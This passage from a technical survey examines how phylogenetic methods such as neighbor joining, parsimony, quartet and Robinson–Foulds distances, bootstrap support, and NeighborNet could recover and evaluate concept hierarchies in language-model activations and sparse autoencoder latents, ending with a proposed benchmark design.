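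A latent may also have several parents because of how SAEs combine features. Bussmann and colleagues describe SAEs that merge independent properties, such as red and triangle, into one "red triangle" latent because this reduces the number of active latents. Such a latent would naturally have two parents even if the model never represented red triangles as a category. AG-SAE requires a child to add something new, which should exclude exact combinations, but the minimum improvement is only 0.03% of the error without any reconstruction. The 23.55% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of the model's concepts that have several parents.

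### Missing ancestors and extra parents

All these methods link latents already in the dictionary, so none can infer a missing ancestor. Suppose splitting has replaced "bird" with separate latents for sparrow and owl. The two rarely fire together, so the co-firing rule does not link them, and there is no parent latent to attach them to. AG-SAE can add new latents, but it adds them where reconstruction errors remain. If the sparrow and owl latents reconstruct their activations perfectly, there is no error to reveal the missing bird latent.

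Tree reconstruction can recover an ancestor concept even when the dictionary has no latent for it. If the activations for sparrow and owl still share a bird component, their distances to each other and to other concepts can show that they belong together. Neighbor joining or recursive grouping would then add a hidden node above them. This requires enough other concepts and a distance that fits the geometry.

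However, these phylogenetic methods assume that a single tree fits the data. Representing concepts with several parents would require network methods that allow conflicting groups. Tree methods also place every concept in the tree, while AG-SAE leaves most of its latents without links. Leaving a latent unlinked can be useful when its concept belongs to no hierarchy, but a missing link could also result from absorption.

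The two approaches also differ in their guarantees. Under the conditions described earlier, some phylogenetic methods provably converge on the true tree as the amount of data grows. Shen and colleagues analyse when their repeated updates settle on a stable graph, but a stable graph can still be wrong. Their evaluation on Gemma uses activation patterns and a language model's judgments, not a reference taxonomy such as WordNet.

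Researchers could combine the approaches by building a tree from concept vectors and comparing its hidden nodes with latents from dictionaries of several sizes. If the node above sparrow and owl matched a bird latent in a small dictionary but no latent in a large one, splitting would be a likely explanation for the missing parent. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

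## Checking whether a recovered tree is right

A recovered tree can fit its data closely, stay the same when researchers repeat the analysis, and still be wrong. The most direct check is to compare it with a taxonomy that was not used to build it. Researchers also need controls that show how good a tree would look if the activations contained no taxonomy.

### Shared splits and shared quartets

The Robinson–Foulds distance counts the splits that appear in only one of two trees. It ignores splits that separate a single taxon from the rest, because every tree has them. Pompei, Loreto and Tria (2011), in *On the accuracy of language trees*, divide the count by the total number of splits in both trees:

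$$\mathrm{RF}=\frac{i_1+i_2-2e}{i_1+i_2}.$$

Here *i*₁ and *i*₂ are the numbers of internal branches in the two trees, and *e* is the number of splits they share. The result is 0 for identical topologies and 1 for trees with no splits in common.

A reference tree of six concepts might pair sparrow with penguin, trout with eel, and oak with daisy. A reconstruction method might instead pair penguin with trout, join eel to that pair, and place sparrow on the branch between those three and the plants.

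| Split | Reference tree | Recovered tree |
|---|---|---|
| Oak and daisy against the animals | Yes | Yes |
| Sparrow and penguin against the rest | Yes | No |
| Trout and eel against the rest | Yes | No |
| Penguin and trout against the rest | No | Yes |
| Penguin, trout and eel against the rest | No | Yes |

The distance is (3 + 3 − 2)/6 = 0.67, although penguin is the only concept in the wrong place.

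The quartet distance is the share of all sets of four taxa that the two trees arrange differently. Six concepts form 15 such sets, and the two trees differ on seven, so the distance is 0.47. Random guessing would give 0.67 on average. In this form, both measures compare unrooted trees, so they don't test which concepts are more general. Researchers can test this by rooting both trees with an outgroup and comparing the groups below each node.

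Moving one concept in a tree of *n* concepts affects only the quartets that contain it, a share of 4/*n*, but it can affect a much larger share of the splits. For example, moving one animal from one end of a caterpillar tree of 26 animals to the other changes all 23 internal splits but only 15% of the quartets. *The generalized Robinson-Foulds metric* (2013) shows two very similar rooted trees of ten taxa that have the largest possible Robinson–Foulds distance. *Computational Approaches for Integrating out Subjectivity in Cognate Synonym Selection* (2024) includes an example of two language trees with a Robinson–Foulds distance of 0.15 and a quartet distance of only 0.03.

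The quartet distance has the opposite weakness, because it gives little weight to fine distinctions. With 32 concepts, eight each of birds, fish, trees and flowers, only 16% of the quartets depend on the arrangement within a group. A tree that placed the four groups correctly but arranged the concepts within each group at random would have a quartet distance of about 0.10, even though 24 of the 29 internal splits lie inside the groups and most of those 24 would be wrong.

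Wientzek (2026), in *Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference*, warns of this problem in a tree of 3,399 language varieties. A network learned vectors for words from their pronunciation, and a variant of neighbor joining built the tree from the distances between them. The tree's quartet distance to an expert classification was 0.035, but most quartets include languages from at least two families. For trees built within families of more than 50 languages, the average was about 0.12. The choice of measure also affected which method looked best. A tree built from simple spelling differences had a higher quartet distance, 0.047, but was slightly better at keeping each family together.

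### When the reference has more than two branches at a node

WordNet lists many kinds of bird directly under one node, while neighbor joining always produces two-way branches. The ordinary Robinson–Foulds and quartet distances would both count the extra branches as errors. Pompei and colleagues had the same problem with expert classifications of languages, so they defined versions that count only contradictions. Their Robinson–Foulds score is the share of the recovered tree's splits that conflict with the reference, and their quartet score is the share of quartets resolved by the reference that the recovered tree resolves differently.

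A coarse reference tree is easier to match, so Pompei and colleagues also scored random trees. For African language families, neighbor joining had an average generalised Robinson–Foulds score of 0.29, compared with 0.79 for random trees. For Pacific families, the scores were 0.12 and 0.73. The other two distance algorithms they tried gave similar results.

These scores do not penalise a method for finding too few groups. A star tree, which has no internal branches, cannot conflict with the reference, so its quartet score would be 0, the same as a perfect tree's. If researchers compare neighbor joining with a likelihood method that can return a star when the evidence is weak, they should also report how many of the reference's groups each tree recovers.

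### A close fit to the distances

Cophenetic correlation is the correlation between the distances given to an algorithm and the path lengths on the tree it returns, so it doesn't need a reference. A low value shows that the tree distorts the data, but the tree's groups may not be real even when the value is high.

In *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages*, the team had the translation model M2M-100 translate English sentences into other languages. For each sentence, they recorded how the model's attention was distributed over the English words. They then measured how much of this attention would have to move, and how far, to turn one language's distribution into another's. They averaged the results over sentences to get a table of distances between 81 languages, then built a tree from it with neighbor joining.

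The cophenetic correlation was the 0.988 mentioned in the introduction, and the tree has many of the expected groups, such as the Romance and Slavic languages. But Finnish and Estonian are closer to Lithuanian and Latvian, their unrelated neighbours, than to their relative Hungarian. The team attributes such cases largely to shared vocabulary and cautions against reading the tree as a reconstruction of history.

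Neighbor joining also wrongly placed Yiddish near Austronesian languages such as Tagalog, although the measured distances put Yiddish closer to Western Frisian (1.55) and Luxembourgish (1.61) than to any Austronesian language (1.63 or more). Yiddish and these Austronesian languages are all far from most other languages, and the algorithm's correction for such distances outweighed the small difference. The correlation was high despite this error.

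A tree can have no correct groups even when its path lengths correlate almost perfectly with the distances. In the earlier example with four animals, neighbor joining on ordinary Euclidean distances wrongly paired penguin with eel and sparrow with trout, but the tree's path lengths still had a correlation of 0.9995 with those distances. The topology depends on small differences between the intermediate distances, which have little effect on the correlation because it depends mostly on the longest and shortest ones.

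### Relatedness of species in Evo 2

Goodfire's study of the DNA model Evo 2 compared the model's distances between species with those in an independent tree from the Genome Taxonomy Database, which measures relatedness by mutations in 120 marker genes. The main risk was that related species have similar DNA, so their activations could be similar even if the model had learned nothing about relatedness. Goodfire therefore sampled regions of 4,000 DNA letters at random and separately for each species, covering about 5% of each genome. It averaged the activations over the second half of each region, by which point the model had seen enough DNA to identify the species.

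The team measured distance along a curved surface by linking each species to its 27 nearest neighbours by angle and adding up the angles along the shortest path between two species. This distance rose roughly in line with evolutionary distance except for the most distant pairs, nearly all of which included an unusual order of bacteria without cell walls.

The fitted projection from the introduction had ten dimensions and contained about 70% of the variance. To test it on new groups, the team left out about 20 groups at a time, or 20% of the species. The correlation fell from 0.98 to about 0.9. It did not fall when they left out species at random, presumably because close relatives remained in the training data. A test of a concept tree should likewise hold out whole branches, such as all the birds, instead of scattered words.

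These results are stronger evidence than a cophenetic correlation because the reference is independent. But they compare distances, and short branches could still be wrong despite a correlation of 0.98. Much of the signal may also be simple, since the team could predict positions in the projection, with a correlation of about 0.9, from how often sequences of up to four DNA letters occur in each genome.

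The taxa in both studies have a real history of descent, so the results show only that a network's internal measurements can reflect relationships between the things it processes, not that a model's concepts form a tree.

### Bootstrap support

Bootstrap support, which Felsenstein introduced to phylogenetics in 1985, measures how much a group depends on the particular characters in the data. Researchers draw characters at random from the table, with replacement, until they have a new table of the same size. Some characters appear several times and others not at all. They build a tree from the new table, repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, and report the percentage of trees that contain each group.

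If penguin and sparrow form a group in 930 of the 1,000 trees, the group has 93% support. This does not mean the group is 93% likely to be real, because resampling cannot correct a method that favours the wrong tree. In the earlier example of long-branch attraction, 12.4% of characters supported pairing penguin with eel and 6.8% supported the true pairing. With 1,000 such characters, parsimony would usually give the false pair more than 99% support.

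The bootstrap also assumes that characters are independent. In an earlier example, 2,048 correlated coordinates contained only as much information as 41 independent ones. Resampling those coordinates one by one could make the random error look about seven times smaller than it is. SAE latents can also depend on each other, since a single owl latent can cause gaps in many others.

Researchers could instead resample the prompts to see whether a different set would give the same tree. But if the model associates penguins with fish in nearly every prompt, a group that wrongly puts them together will still have high support.

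### Shuffled labels, untrained networks and word frequency

The simplest control keeps the recovered tree and shuffles the names on its leaves. Draganov and Skiena used it in a study of 81 Indo-European languages. They compared languages by the overall shape of their word vectors, ignoring which vector belonged to which word. They built 144 trees with different settings and scored each against a reference with six measures, then repeated the scoring for 100,000 shuffles. In 484 of the 864 tests, the real tree beat at least 95% of the shuffled ones. About 43 would be expected to do so if the trees contained no information. Yet Draganov and Skiena describe the trees as "not very precise". A tree can pass a shuffle test with only a weak resemblance to the reference, so passing doesn't mean that the tree is accurate.

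Very small trees cannot pass the test, even if they are reconstructed perfectly. The names can be placed on the six-concept reference tree above in only 15 different ways, so a random shuffle would match it exactly one time in 15, or 6.7%, which is too often. A balanced tree of eight concepts has 315 arrangements, which is enough. On a larger tree, a reconstruction may pass just by separating plants from animals. Shuffling names only within broad groups, for example exchanging birds with other birds, tests finer structure.

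An untrained network controls for structure that comes from the input. If a model's tokenizer splits "swordfish" and "catfish" so that both end in the token "fish", their activations may be similar even when the network's weights are random. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on randomly initialised language models and still got plausible automatic explanations of the latents. Researchers should therefore also build a tree from an untrained copy of the model and credit training only with the improvement over that tree.

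Rare words tend to have longer vectors, so word frequency needs a separate control. Researchers could build a tree using only differences in the logarithm of word frequency. These are distances between points on a line, so they would pass the four-point test. If this tree matched WordNet about as well as the tree from activations did, the activation tree's match would provide little evidence about the model's concepts. Comparison with a tree built from co-occurrence counts would instead test whether the activations contain any taxonomic information beyond the text statistics that Nava and Wyart describe.

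### Comparing layers

Trees from different layers can differ, and choosing the layer whose tree best matches WordNet would overstate the method's accuracy. Goodfire used layer 24 of 32 because classifiers for taxonomic groups worked best there. This is reasonable for testing whether the model contains taxonomic information. But to estimate how well a method would recover an unknown taxonomy, researchers have to choose the layer using concepts other than the ones being tested.

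Middle layers also tend to have one dominant direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that it accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in ten models. The cause is a few extremely large values, often at the first position in the text. Leaving out that position reduced the direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Researchers should therefore avoid placing the concept word first and check whether the tree changes when they remove the dominant direction.

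### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents if their random starting values, set by a seed, differ. Researchers usually count a latent as shared if the other dictionary contains one whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. The results vary widely:

| Study | Model | Latents that recur in another run |
|---|---|---|
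| Paulo and Belrose (2025) | Llama-3-8B | About 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | About 75% on average |
| Delisle and Tan | Ten models, middle layers | 44–68% |

Delisle and Tan cite the 30% figure from Paulo and Belrose's earlier work. Differences in the matching rule probably explain little of this range, since both Gerasimov's team and Delisle and Tan got nearly the same results when they allowed each latent only one partner. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses a stricter test, in which the encoder vectors must match as well as the directions.

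Stability varies widely between latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs and found that many latents recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. The stable latents fired more than twice as often and more often had explanations involving meaning or grammar, while the unstable ones often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Latents for broad categories such as animal may therefore be more stable than average, but no one appears to have measured this for a taxonomy.

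The latents with the largest effect on the model's predictions can be the least stable. In five of Delisle and Tan's models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important latents recurred in another run, because different SAEs had rebuilt the dominant direction from different sets of latents. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training the SAEs, the share that recurred rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

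A different set of latents gives parsimony a different table of traits. If a tree of 26 animals depended on 23 latents that each had an independent 75% chance of recurring, a second dictionary would contain about 17 of them on average and all 23 only 0.1% of the time. Distances between the activations themselves don't depend on the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents from different runs span much the same subspace, even though their individual directions differ.

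Researchers can build a tree from each of several separately trained dictionaries and report how often each group appears, much as they do with the bootstrap. Agreement among the trees would rule out accidents of a single training run, but not absorption, because the training objective rewards it in every run.

Dictionary size also affects how well SAEs recover a hierarchy. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that produce one vector for a whole text. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. For three hierarchies, including one of species, the SAEs recovered every level best with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. Some broad latents became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then returned at larger sizes.

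This conflicts with the view that wider dictionaries steadily lose broad concepts. Peng and colleagues argue that the result depends on letting a suitable number of latents be active at once. In their theory, a concept is recovered when a latent matches it closely enough, so a recovered "bird" latent may still miss penguins. It is also unclear whether the result holds for activations at individual words, where researchers have measured most absorption.

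### Displaying conflict

All these checks assume there is one tree to find. WordNet gives some nouns, such as dog, several parents, and about a quarter of AG-SAE's latents with parents had more than one. Size, habitat and use by people also cut across biological groups. A tree method has to leave out such relations, and the finished tree doesn't show which ones are missing.

A split network can show conflicting groups together. Bryant and Huson (2023), in *NeighborNet*, describe the most widely used way to build one. The algorithm first arranges the taxa in a circle, using a criterion much like neighbor joining's. It then considers every split that a straight line across the circle could make and gives each a weight λ of zero or more, so that

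$$d(x,y)\approx\sum_{S\ \text{separates}\ x,y}\lambda_S.$$

Finally, it draws the network, with a set of parallel lines for each split. If the splits don't conflict, the drawing is an ordinary tree.

In the earlier example with penguin, sparrow, dolphin and dog, suppose the squared distance between the bird and mammal components is 4 and the squared length of the aquatic component is 1. NeighborNet arranges the animals in the order penguin, sparrow, dog, dolphin and draws a rectangle with one animal attached to each corner. The sides of length 4 separate birds from mammals, and the sides of length 1 separate aquatic animals from land animals. Neighbor joining draws a single middle branch of length 3.5 between birds and mammals and doesn't show the split between aquatic and land animals.

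NeighborNet's circle limits which conflicts it can show. Suppose the vectors also contained a component for walking, shared by penguin and dog. Penguin and dog are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two, and NeighborNet could not show that split along with the others.

Bryant and Huson compare a split network to a scatter plot, which helps people look at data before they choose a model. Its internal nodes usually don't represent ancestors, so a corner of the rectangle is not a concept such as bird. They also warn that Euclidean distances are poorly suited to the method, which is another reason to try squared or logarithmic distances. Their software reports how well the network fits, and for biological sequences the fit is usually above 90%. But a good fit is weak evidence, because for 26 concepts the method can adjust 325 weights to match 325 distances,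 while a tree has only 49 branches.

Delta plots, which Barbara Holland and colleagues introduced in 2002, show how much conflict there is without drawing a network. For each set of four taxa, they use the three sums from the four-point condition:

$$\delta=\frac{\text{largest}-\text{middle}}{\text{largest}-\text{smallest}}.$$

This is the ratio suggested earlier for telling a star from a tree with real groups. It is 0.25 for the four animals above, because the habitat component is a quarter as large as the difference between birds and mammals. A delta plot is a histogram of the ratio over all sets of four. Researchers can also average the ratio over the sets that contain a given concept, which could identify penguin or dolphin as a source of conflict. An overall average can hide these concepts, as it hid similar cases in the earlier comparison of whole language models.

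### A test with known trees

The following design, proposed here, would compare distance, parsimony and likelihood methods in two stages.

In the first stage, researchers would create artificial activations from trees of 8, 16 and 32 concepts, both balanced and caterpillar-shaped. They would generate half the data from perpendicular refinements and half from exponentially falling similarity, varying the noise, branch lengths, correlations between coordinates and strength of an attribute such as habitat. Some data sets should contain no groups, to measure how often each method reports groups anyway. With 200 trees for each setting, the standard error of a success rate would be at most about 3.5 percentage points.

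To study absorption, researchers could first remove entries from a perfect table of latents, either independently or for the same concept in many latents. They could then train real SAEs on the artificial activations, so that absorption arises from training. They would run each tree-reconstruction method on the same concepts, with average-linkage clustering as a baseline.

Earlier derivations already predict where several of these methods should fail:

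| Method | Condition | Failure expected when |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor joining, ordinary Euclidean distance | Perpendicular refinements, outer branches of 2 and 0.1 | Middle branch is below about 0.43 |
| Neighbor joining, squared distance | Two kinds of animal that share a habitat attribute | Attribute is larger than the difference between kinds |
| Parsimony | Flip probability *P* on two long branches, *Q* on the rest | *P*² exceeds *Q*(1 − *Q*) |
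| Parsimony | Animal latents that miss owl | They outnumber the narrower latents that group owl with other animals |
| Likelihood with independent errors | One bird latent, one fish latent, 19.1% misses, 1% false firings | Three or more animal latents miss owl |

If the failures occurred elsewhere, either a derivation or the software would be wrong, and researchers could find out which before using real activations.

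Artificial data cannot show which assumptions hold in a language model. Pompei and colleagues make the same point about simulated evolution, so they tested their methods on expert classifications. In the second stage, researchers would therefore use WordNet. They could use tools and foods to choose the layer, prompts, distance, dictionary and thresholds, fix these choices, then run every method once on animals and plants. The prompts should not mention categories. If a noun has several parents, researchers should score only the quartets on which all its parents agree.

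They would score each tree with the generalised quartet and Robinson–Foulds measures, both overall and separately for broad and fine groups, and count how many of WordNet's groups it recovers. They would score the untrained network's tree and the word-frequency tree the same way. *Reconstructing Cell Lineage Trees from Phenotypic Features with Metric Learning* (2025) similarly uses Robinson–Foulds and quartet distances to compare reconstructed family trees of cells with known ones.

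A harder test is to compare how well the reference tree and nearly identical trees fit the activations. A fully resolved tree of 26 concepts has 46 neighbours that differ from it by one exchange of groups across an internal branch. Where WordNet resolves a branch, the correct arrangement should fit better than the two alternatives at that branch. This test would reveal small errors that a shuffle test misses, such as the misplaced dolphin in the earlier example.

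Concepts in the same subtree share many errors, so the number of separate subtrees matters more than the number of words when comparing methods. With 20 subtrees that don't overlap, one method would have to beat another on at least 15 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If a method succeeded on the artificial trees but failed on WordNet, then probably either the activations don't have the geometry it assumes or the model's own hierarchy differs from WordNet's. Split networks of the failed subtrees could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether the concepts formed different clear groups or no clear groups.
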